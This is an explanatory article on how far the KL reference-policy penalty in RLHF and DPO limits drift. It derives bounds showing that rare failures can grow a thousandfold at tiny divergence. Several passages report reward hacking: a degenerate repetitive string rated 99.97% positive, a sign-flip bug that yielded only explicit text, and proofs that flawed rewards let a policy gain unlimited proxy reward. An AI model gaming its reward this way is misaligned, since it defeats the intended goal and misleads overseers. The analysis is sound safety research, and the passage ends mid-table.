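# How much the reference-policy anchor limits drift in preference tuning

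## What the reference-policy anchor is and what it is meant to limit

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which a model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better, instead of from examples to imitate. It normally follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In both, the training objective includes a comparison with the reference policy, a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one training starts from. This comparison acts as an anchor by penalizing moves away from the reference, so in principle the model moves only where the judgements favour the change enough to outweigh the penalty.

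How tightly the anchor holds is harder to say than its short formula suggests, and the answer depends on what exactly the formula measures.

### Policies, preferences and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so for a given prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution over responses $y$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

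In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave a model short book excerpts to continue. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying papers. The starting model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, had one of the visitors ask to speak to an officer. After preference tuning for cheerful text, a typical continuation had the constable stand up and smile, pleased to see them.

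The preference data behind that change were choices by paid labellers, who saw four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. Most later work uses pairs, so that each record holds a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. From such records developers train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in score:

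$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

### KL divergence, worked by hand

The anchor measures how far the policy has moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

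The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat is an average log-ratio of 1, a factor of about 2.7.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the police-station prompt has only two possible continuations, a cheerful one and a neutral one. The reference policy gives the cheerful one 10% and the neutral one 90%. After training, the policy gives each 50%. Then

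$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} = 0.805 - 0.294 = 0.511 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number, 0.368 nats, so KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, though people often call it one. The version above is the *reverse* KL, which averages over the trained policy's responses and is the usual penalty in RLHF. The *forward* KL averages over the reference policy's responses.

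The two directions can give very different values. If training makes the policy always cheerful, the reverse KL is $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats, while the forward KL is infinite, because a continuation that the reference produces 90% of the time now has probability zero. If the policy instead gives half its probability to a continuation that the reference would produce once in a million tries, the reverse KL is about 6.2 nats and the forward KL only 0.69. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise explains that reverse KL penalizes a model for putting probability where the other distribution has little, while responses the model has stopped producing contribute almost nothing. A reverse-KL anchor is therefore much better at discouraging novelty than at preserving variety, although it does some of both.

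Real responses have many tokens, and the divergence of a whole response is a sum over them, so a figure in nats means little without the response length.

### The objective and its exact solution

RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward a policy must gain to offset one more nat of divergence from the reference policy. In practice, the software subtracts $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from the reward of each sampled response, which on average equals the divergence penalty. The objective averages both the reward and the penalty over the prompts in the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and includes no other prompts.

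This problem has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to find. Flip the sign, so that the task becomes a minimization, and divide by $\beta$. The quantity to minimize, for each prompt, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm as a factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ on the reference probability. The product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$ does not sum to one, so divide it by its own total, $Z(x)$, and call the result $\pi^*$:

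$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward. In *Lecture 10* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference".

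In the police-station case, let the cheerful continuation have reward 1 and the neutral one reward 0. The exact solution then depends on $\beta$ as follows.

| $\beta$ | Cheerful share | Reverse KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.455 | 50% | 0.51 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats |

The middle row can be checked by comparing three policies at $\beta = 0.455$. The objective is 0.27 for the even split, 0.10 for a policy that stays at the reference, and −0.05 for one that is always cheerful.

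In the optimal policy, a response with probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero, whatever its reward. The odds between any two responses that the reference can produce change by a factor of $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is their difference in reward. This factor grows very fast as $\beta$ shrinks. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1 over the reference's outputs and set $\beta$ to 0.1 and 0.03 for their two summarization tasks. A reward difference of one standard deviation then multiplies the odds by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 300 trillion at $\beta = 0.03$. Taken literally, the formula implies that an anchor at these strengths hardly restrains the optimal policy wherever the reward model assigns clearly different rewards.

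Training usually stops before the policy reaches the optimum. On a test task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best achievable reward at each divergence, their policies fell well below it after two million sampled continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap. The final policy therefore depends on the length of training as well as on $\beta$.

### How DPO keeps the anchor as a ratio

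Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can read the exact solution backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences in terms of two policies, with no reward model in it. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

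$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is the *implicit reward* of a response. In the running example, with the policy at an even split and $\beta = 0.455$, the log-ratios are 1.609 for the cheerful continuation and −0.588 for the neutral one. Their difference times $\beta$ is 1.0, the reward gap that produced the even split.

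*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" into the loss through the reference model. That is a fair description of the derivation, but it needs some care when applied to the loss itself. RLHF samples responses from the policy during training and applies a KL penalty to them. The DPO loss contains no KL term and draws no samples. For each record, it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, one for each of two responses written beforehand. The two methods agree at the exact optimum, given enough data of the right kind. Away from that optimum they may differ, and the DPO loss has known ways of letting the policy drift from the reference.

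The reference may not be the model that generated the data. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred responses and use it as the reference.

### Where the penalty came from, and what it was for

The idea predates chatbots and appears in KL control, a branch of control theory that studies agents that maximize reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate melodies and the text codes of drug-like molecules. Their melody network had learned from real tunes, but the tunes it generated wandered, so they added rules of music theory as a reward. Earlier projects had used pretraining only as a starting point and let reinforcement learning overwrite it. Jaques and colleagues instead kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalized the new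 network's KL divergence from it. They did this because hand-written rewards are incomplete and often "cannot be fully trusted". They wanted the network to keep following the data where the rules gave no guidance, and to keep producing varied samples.

Ziegler and colleagues carried the penalty over to a language model with a learned reward. They had the same concern about variety, plus two specific to this setting. The reward model had learned from the reference's samples, so its scores meant little for very different text. The labellers also judged only style, so the reward did not measure coherence or staying on topic, and the penalty had to preserve them.

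Ziegler and colleagues used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward and removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The tuned model then answered different story excerpts with the same string of words, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness still produced gibberish, so the fluency must come from the reference rather than from variety in general. With the penalty in place and human choices as the source of reward, labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time, and the continuations read like ordinary fiction.

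Rafailov and colleagues give much the same reasons: the anchor keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The collapse would happen even with a flawless reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy that only maximizes expected reward puts all of its probability on the single best response, or on a handful if several tie.

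Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalized objective as Bayesian inference, with the reference as a prior belief about what text should look like and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. The exact solution $\pi^*$ is then the posterior, and training is an attempt to approximate it. (The objective is an evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a computable quantity that never exceeds a log-likelihood too hard to compute directly.) Training can therefore go wrong in two ways, by aiming at a bad posterior or by failing to reach a good one. On this reading, the anchor is not a hard limit on drift, because enough evidence can overwhelm any prior short of certainty, and halving $\beta$ has the same effect as counting all the evidence twice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation gives little help in choosing $\beta$ and does not explain why reward in real RLHF runs tends to grow in proportion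 to the square root of the divergence.

### A price, a cap and a limit on step size

The KL term is a penalty, although papers often call it a constraint. Its coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence from the reference policy, but it doesn't fix the final divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust $\beta$ at each step, raising it by up to 2% when the divergence was above the target and lowering it by up to 2% when it was below. The target was 10 nats for their cheerful-text runs and 6 for a related task that rewarded vivid description. A controller like this makes the penalty act more like a constraint. According to Lambert, practice has since moved back to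 a small fixed $\beta$ or none, so in most current runs nobody sets the final divergence in advance.

A true constraint sets a limit on KL that cannot be exceeded to gain more reward. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced a reinforcement learning method that maximizes reward under such a constraint, $\mathrm{KL} \le \delta$. This KL is measured between the policies just before and just after an update, and does not involve the reference model used in RLHF.

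The same goes for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues and most early RLHF projects used. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the cap with clipping. For each token, the algorithm takes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and removes any incentive to push it outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. After each round the new policy becomes the old one, and the band applies to changes from there. Twenty rounds that each raise a token's probability by a factor of 1.2 take it from 1% to 38%, and the cheerful-text runs had nearly two thousand rounds. The ratio can also leave the band within a single round. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that clipping defines no formal trust region and that an update can go arbitrarily far past the clipping boundary. Many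 language-model projects also take only one gradient step per batch of samples, and Lambert explains that clipping then has no effect. Clipping makes training steadier, but only the KL term compares the policy with its starting point.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The KL penalty keeps the model close to its reference" can mean three different things.

1. The training objective contains a term that ties the policy to a reference.
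2. The trained policy ends up at a small divergence from that reference.
3. The trained policy behaves much as the reference did, in the respects one cares about.

Anyone with the training code can check whether the objective contains such a term. RLHF objectives usually do, and Lambert describes a KL term against a reference as the most popular form of regularization as of 2026. Many recent recipes for training reasoning models and software agents, which learn more from automatic checkers than from human preferences, have dropped the KL term.

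We can only tell whether the divergence is small by measuring it on the finished model. The exact solution allows very large shifts when $\beta$ is small, and Ziegler's diverging seeds show that the coefficient alone does not determine the divergence.

The same experiments give reason to doubt that the KL penalty limits changes in behaviour. Even with the penalty on, the model that Ziegler and colleagues tuned to summarize news articles copied heavily from them. It opened its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, compared with about 10% for the original model. In another case, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated text while still pulling the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model ended up writing only sexually explicit text,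 in fluent English, even when the prompt was innocent.

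## What a small divergence guarantees about rare behaviours

A trained policy's reverse KL from its reference is one number for the whole distribution over responses. The limit it places on a particular behaviour depends mostly on how often the reference showed that behaviour. For any yes-or-no behaviour, a short derivation gives the exact limit.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give a good example of a rare behaviour in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens. The secure answer calls a function whose running time doesn't depend on the tokens. The failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Failures were so rare before and after fine-tuning on secure code that 2,000 samples typically contained none.

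### The cost of changing how often a behaviour occurs

Take one prompt, and let $E$ be the set of responses that show the behaviour. The reference gives $E$ a total probability $q$, and the trained policy gives it $p$. The policy's probability for a response in $E$ is then $p$ times the probability of that response given that the behaviour occurs, so the log-ratio splits in two:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \ln\frac{p}{q} + \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid E)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid E)}.$$

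For a response outside $E$, the same split holds with $1-p$ and $1-q$. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence, which both Reichherzer and colleagues and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) write out for rare failures:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \underbrace{p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{d(p\,\|\,q)} + p\,K_E + (1-p)\,K_{\bar E}.$$

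Here $K_E$ is the divergence between the two models' distributions over failing responses, and $K_{\bar E}$ is the divergence between their distributions over all other responses. Neither can be negative, so the total divergence is at least $d(p\,\|\,q)$, the divergence between the models when each response is recorded only as failing or not failing.

The policy that meets this bound exactly multiplies the probability of every response in $E$ by $p/q$ and of every other response by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. Such a model writes the same insecure lines as its reference, in the same proportions, only more often. In the police-station example, raising the cheerful continuation from 10% to 50% in this way produced a divergence of 0.511 nats. The divergences for rarer behaviours are as follows.

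| Rate under the reference | Rate under the policy | Least reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0036 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.059 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 5.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | always | 11.5 |
| 1 in 100 | never | 0.010 |

A failure can become a thousand times more common, rising from 1 in 100,000 responses to 1 in 100, with a divergence of only 0.059 nats. The log-ratio for each failing response is large, about 6.9, but only 1% of the policy's responses fail. The divergence becomes substantial only when the behaviour makes up a large share of all responses. Removing a behaviour takes even less divergence. If the reference shows a protective behaviour 1% of the time, such as warning about a dangerous drug interaction, a policy that never shows it needs a divergence of only 0.010 nats.

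These divergences are small compared with those that RLHF projects have accepted. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats in their cheerful-text runs. That would be enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference shows it at least once in about 22,000 responses, or to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to 76%.

The bound gives the least divergence at which a new rate is possible, but it doesn't predict what training will do. A policy could use all 10 nats on tone and layout, which would enter through $K_E$ and $K_{\bar E}$, and leave $p$ equal to $q$. Whether the rate rises depends on whether the reward favours the behaviour. The reweighted policy above is also the exact RLHF optimum for a reward that gives the behaviour a fixed bonus and scores everything else equally. A bonus of $6.9\beta$ takes the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. At $\beta = 0.1$ that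 bonus is 0.69, which is an error of about two-thirds of a standard deviation in the reward model if rewards are scaled as Ziegler and colleagues scaled them. Training could therefore plausibly reach the lowest-divergence policy, although nothing forces it to. When Reichherzer and colleagues deliberately pushed their model towards the failure, along directions taken from six fine-tuned checkpoints, the failure rate rose with the divergence in nearly the same way each time.

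### Pinsker's inequality

Many published guarantees rest on a simpler bound. The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

$$|p-q| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

At 0.059 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any behaviour's probability to about 17 percentage points. This is close to the exact limit for a behaviour that the reference policy shows half the time, which can rise to 67% under the two-outcome bound. For a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in 100,000 responses, Pinsker's inequality excludes only rates above about 17%, whereas the exact limit is 1%.

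A developer using Pinsker's inequality would need a divergence below 0.0002 nats to certify that the probability of such a failure stays below 1 in 100. The two-outcome bound allows a divergence about 300 times larger. Pinsker's inequality doesn't depend on $q$, so it gives the same limit on the change in probability for an outcome the reference produces half the time as for a catastrophe it almost never produces.

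*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) proves a safety guarantee of this type, in which the trained model's harm is at most the reference's harm plus $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At 0.059 nats, that allows an increase of 0.34. The paper notes that one can keep the factor of one half from Pinsker's inequality, which brings the allowed increase back to 0.17. The theorem is correct, but it offers little reassurance about harms that were rare in the reference model.

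Pinsker's inequality is a special case of a limit on average scores. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, considers rewards with sub-Gaussian tails under the reference, meaning that extreme scores become rare at least as fast as under a bell curve. For these rewards, the average can rise by at most a constant times the square root of the KL. A reward of 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise meets this condition, and its limit is Pinsker's inequality. Mroueh notes that earlier experiments had found reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL. The theorem gives an upper bound of this form but doesn't explain why training runs would follow it.

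### Averaging over prompts

The analysis so far has considered only one prompt. The training objective averages the divergence over prompts, and this average can be small even if the policy's behaviour changes completely on a few of them.

Suppose the policy matches its reference exactly on 999 prompts out of every 1,000. On the remaining one, a failure that the reference produces once in 100,000 responses becomes certain. The divergence on that prompt is 11.5 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.0115, so anyone who tracked only the average would think the model had barely changed.

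Because $d(p\,\|\,q)$ is convex, the two-outcome bound still holds for averages, so the average divergence is at least $d$ evaluated at the average rates. In this example the overall failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Spreading that rise evenly over all prompts would require an average divergence of only about 0.004 nats. Concentrating it on one prompt requires about three times as much, which is still very little. A small average divergence therefore limits the overall failure rate to some extent, but places almost no limit on the rate for a particular prompt.

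*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves the corresponding point for a different measure, the rise in a model's loss on a set of safety examples. The average rise can stay within a limit while a small group of prompts degrades badly, provided enough easy examples balance them. With an average limit of 0.05, for instance, the loss can rise by 5 on one example in 100 and stay the same on the others. A rise of 5 cuts the probability of the safe answer by a factor of about 150. An alternative, named in the paper's title, is the chance constraint, which limits how often large degradations may occur instead of their average size.

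Prompts outside the measured set add nothing to the average divergence, and the prompts used in training can differ from those a model receives later. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained models with a system prompt instructing them to refuse harmful requests, then removed it for testing because users of open models may not include it. In the runs with a KL penalty, the penalty applied to responses written under the safety prompt. A small divergence on those responses would not limit the rate of unsafe responses when the prompt is absent.

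### Where a divergence limit does protect

If the reference gives a response probability zero, any policy that gives it positive probability has infinite reverse KL. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, take this as a reason to prefer KL to total variation as a safety limit. Under a total-variation limit of 0.01, a policy can move 1% of its probability onto one response, and the total variation is the same whether the reference gave that response a probability of one in ten or zero. They prove that a policy which maximizes value under a total-variation limit raises the probability only of value-maximizing actions. When the reward is flawed and its maximum is harmful, those are the actions one would want to suppress. The result holds even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

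The guarantee about impossible responses rarely applies to language models, though, because their final softmax layer gives every token a positive probability, which makes every response of finite length possible. Protection against a response depends instead on how improbable it is under the reference policy, and grows only logarithmically with rarity. Making a behaviour certain takes 2.3 nats more divergence if the behaviour is ten times rarer.

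Small divergences protect common behaviours better than rare ones. At 0.059 nats, a behaviour that the reference shows 90% of the time can't fall below 78%. But this protection is lost at fairly low divergences, since 0.69 nats is enough to raise a behaviour's probability from 50% to 100%.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the same formula to calculate how much divergence it takes to reverse a decision. The setting is business advice, where a commercial AI system recommends one of two options and the vendor's training limits how far prompts and context can shift it. Park models that limit as a KL budget around the system's usual recommendation. Reversal means that the favoured option drops below 50%, which requires at least

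$$d\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,p_0\big) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{4\,p_0(1-p_0)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the favoured option at baseline. The threshold is 0.51 nats when $p_0$ is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. Park concludes that strong alignment "becomes effectively irreversible when deviation budgets are small".

That holds for budgets of about one nat. It looks less convincing at the divergences of early RLHF, because each further nine in $p_0$ adds only about 1.15 nats to the budget needed to reverse a decision. A budget of 10 nats would be enough to reverse one that the baseline model makes differently only once in two billion runs. Park's budgets describe how far a finished model responds to its users rather than what training allows, but the arithmetic is the same.

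### A ceiling on every response at the exact optimum

The penalized objective gives a stronger guarantee than a KL limit, on the condition that training reaches the exact optimum. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, where $Z$ is the reference's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ and so lies between 1 and $\exp(R/\beta)$. It follows that

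$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use this bound to discard in advance any candidate policy that exceeds it, since no such policy can be optimal. The bound holds for every response to every prompt, not only on average, and it limits how far a response's probability can fall as well as rise.

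The protection depends on $\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, tuning can multiply a behaviour's probability by at most $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A behaviour that starts at one in a billion then stays below 1 in 45,000, even if it gets the highest reward and everything else gets the lowest. Under the same conditions, a behaviour that starts at 1 in 100,000 could reach 18%. At $\beta = 0.03$, the limit gives no useful protection against either behaviour.

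Real reward models often have no fixed range, and scaling rewards to a standard deviation of 1 doesn't create one. A single response with an extreme score can raise $R$ well above the typical spread.

Training also stops short of the optimum, and a nearly optimal policy can exceed the ceiling that applies to the optimal one. By the derivation in the previous section, a policy's shortfall in the objective on a given prompt is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so the two-outcome bound applies again with the optimum in place of the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that shows a failure once in 100 responses, where the optimal policy would show it once in 100,000, can fall short by as little as $0.1 \times 0.059$, or about 0.006 units of reward. A developer would probably not notice a gap that small in a training curve.

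### A tail that moves while the divergence shrinks

Some risks depend on a system's worst responses rather than on the frequency of one behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study a developer who tests a model on perhaps a million inputs and then deploys it on billions. Each input has a risk score that measures how close the model comes to failing, and they focus on the score that one input in $N$ exceeds. They construct a case in which the KL divergence between the score distributions in testing and deployment is small, but the one-in-$N$ scores are not close.

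In testing, the scores follow an exponential distribution, so that one input in $N$ exceeds $\ln N$. The deployment distribution is the same except for a small share, $2/N$, of inputs from a shifted copy whose scores all lie above $\ln N + D$. At least two inputs in $N$ now exceed that level, so the one-in-$N$ score has risen by at least $D$. The divergence is at most

$$\frac{3}{N}\ln\!\big(1+2e^{D}\big),$$

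which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, for any fixed $D$. With $N$ at one million and $D = 10$, it is at most 0.00003 nats. Yet inputs with a score above 23.8, which occur about once in 22 billion in testing, occur at least twice in a million in deployment.

The paper compares two sets of inputs, but its proof uses only the two distributions of a score, so it also applies to a policy and its reference. The proof applies the two-outcome bound to the event of a very high score. The divergence goes to zero because the construction moves further into the tail as $N$ grows. At a fixed level, such as the worst response in 1,000, a small enough divergence does keep the two scores close. The result therefore rules out only a single divergence threshold that would be safe at every scale of deployment.

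Schwarzer and Niekum also give a condition that controls the tail. If no high score is more than $\rho$ times as frequent in deployment as in testing, the one-in-$N$ score in deployment is no worse than the one-in-$\rho N$ score in testing. The exact RLHF optimum satisfies this condition with $\rho = e^{R/\beta}$. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned policy's one-in-a-million response could be as bad as the reference policy's one-in-22-billion response.

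### What stricter measures would limit

KL allows these changes because it averages the log-ratio, and a large log-ratio on few responses makes a small average. Other measures give the large ratios more weight. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, without the logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

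If a tuned policy has chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ from the reference policy, a behaviour with reference rate $q$ has a tuned rate $p \le \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,q}$. A rare behaviour can still become much more common, but the limit tightens as $q$ falls. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ to measure how far a policy's outputs have moved from the data that trained the reward model. Chi-squared preference optimization, a variant of DPO, includes this divergence in its training objective.

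The Rényi divergences form a family that connects these measures. The divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y \pi(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad\text{which implies}\qquad p \le \big(q\,e^{D_\alpha}\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $D_\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence and the exponent goes to zero, so this bound no longer restricts $p$. At order 2, $D_\alpha$ equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ and the exponent is one half. As the order goes to infinity, $D_\alpha$ becomes the largest log-ratio of any response, and the bound becomes $p \le q\,e^{D_\infty}$. All three divergences are in nats, so we can compare them on the earlier examples.

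| Measure | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to always | 1 in 100 to never | Highest rate that 1 nat allows from 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.059 | 11.5 | 0.010 | 12% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 0.010 | 0.4% |
| Maximum log-ratio | 6.9 | 11.5 | 0.010 | 0.003% |

The measures differ most when a rare behaviour becomes somewhat less rare. A policy that always shows the behaviour has the same divergence under all of them, because every response it gives has the same log-ratio and averaging does not lower the value.

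Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, chose the maximum log-ratio for this reason. They wanted to limit how often a model reproduces a copyrighted work, relative to a safe model that never had access to it. If the log-ratio is at most $k$ bits, no event is more than $2^k$ times as probable as under the safe model. They also prove a version for KL, which requires the log-ratio to stay near its average except with some small probability $\delta$, and this $\delta$ is added to the bound.

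Because of that condition, the theorem does not protect against the rare failure in the table. The log-ratio is 6.9 on 1% of responses and about −0.01 on the rest, with an average of 0.059. The failures are the exceptions, so $\delta$ is at least 1%, and the theorem cannot guarantee a failure rate below the 1% already reached.

A stricter measure isn't necessarily a better training penalty. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* compared reverse KL with chi-squared regularization for a model trained to produce rare failures so that researchers could estimate their frequency. Reverse KL gave more even weights across the sampled failures, which an accurate estimate requires. The maximum log-ratio is hard to measure in practice because a single response can determine it, and no sample of practical size is sure to contain that response.

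The removal column is the same for all three measures because removing a rare behaviour only slightly raises the probability of everything else. A developer who wants to keep a rare warning or refusal would need a limit on the ratio in the opposite direction, such as the forward KL.

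## Proofs that a KL limit can be exploited when the reward or the reference is flawed

A KL limit allows rare behaviours to become common, but training pushes the policy towards them only if the reward favours them. In RLHF, the reward model approximates human judgement, and the reference policy approximates the people whose writing it learned from. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that certain errors in the reward allow a policy to gain unlimited proxy reward while barely diverging from the reference and without getting any better. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can stay close to an imitator of people while doing things those people would never do.

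### Light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the reward model's error. Over responses sampled from the reference policy, each of these has a distribution, and the proofs depend on how fast the chance of a very high value falls off. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if that chance shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

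$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,P(X > t) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a > 0.$$

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed, like the bell curve. Financial returns are a standard heavy-tailed example. When two independent heavy-tailed values have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.

### Unlimited reward at vanishing divergence

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference. Pick a gain $c$ and a much larger threshold $t$. Now build a new policy by raising the total probability of all responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, and scaling every other response down to make room. This is the lowest-divergence policy from the previous section, with "scores above $t$" as the behaviour. A share $c/t$ of its responses now scores at least $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The divergence is

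$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(U>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the bound goes to zero as the threshold rises. The table gives the divergence of this policy for a gain of at least 10 under three reward distributions.

| Chance of a score above $t$ | $t$ = 1,000 | $t$ = 10,000 | $t$ = 1,000,000 |
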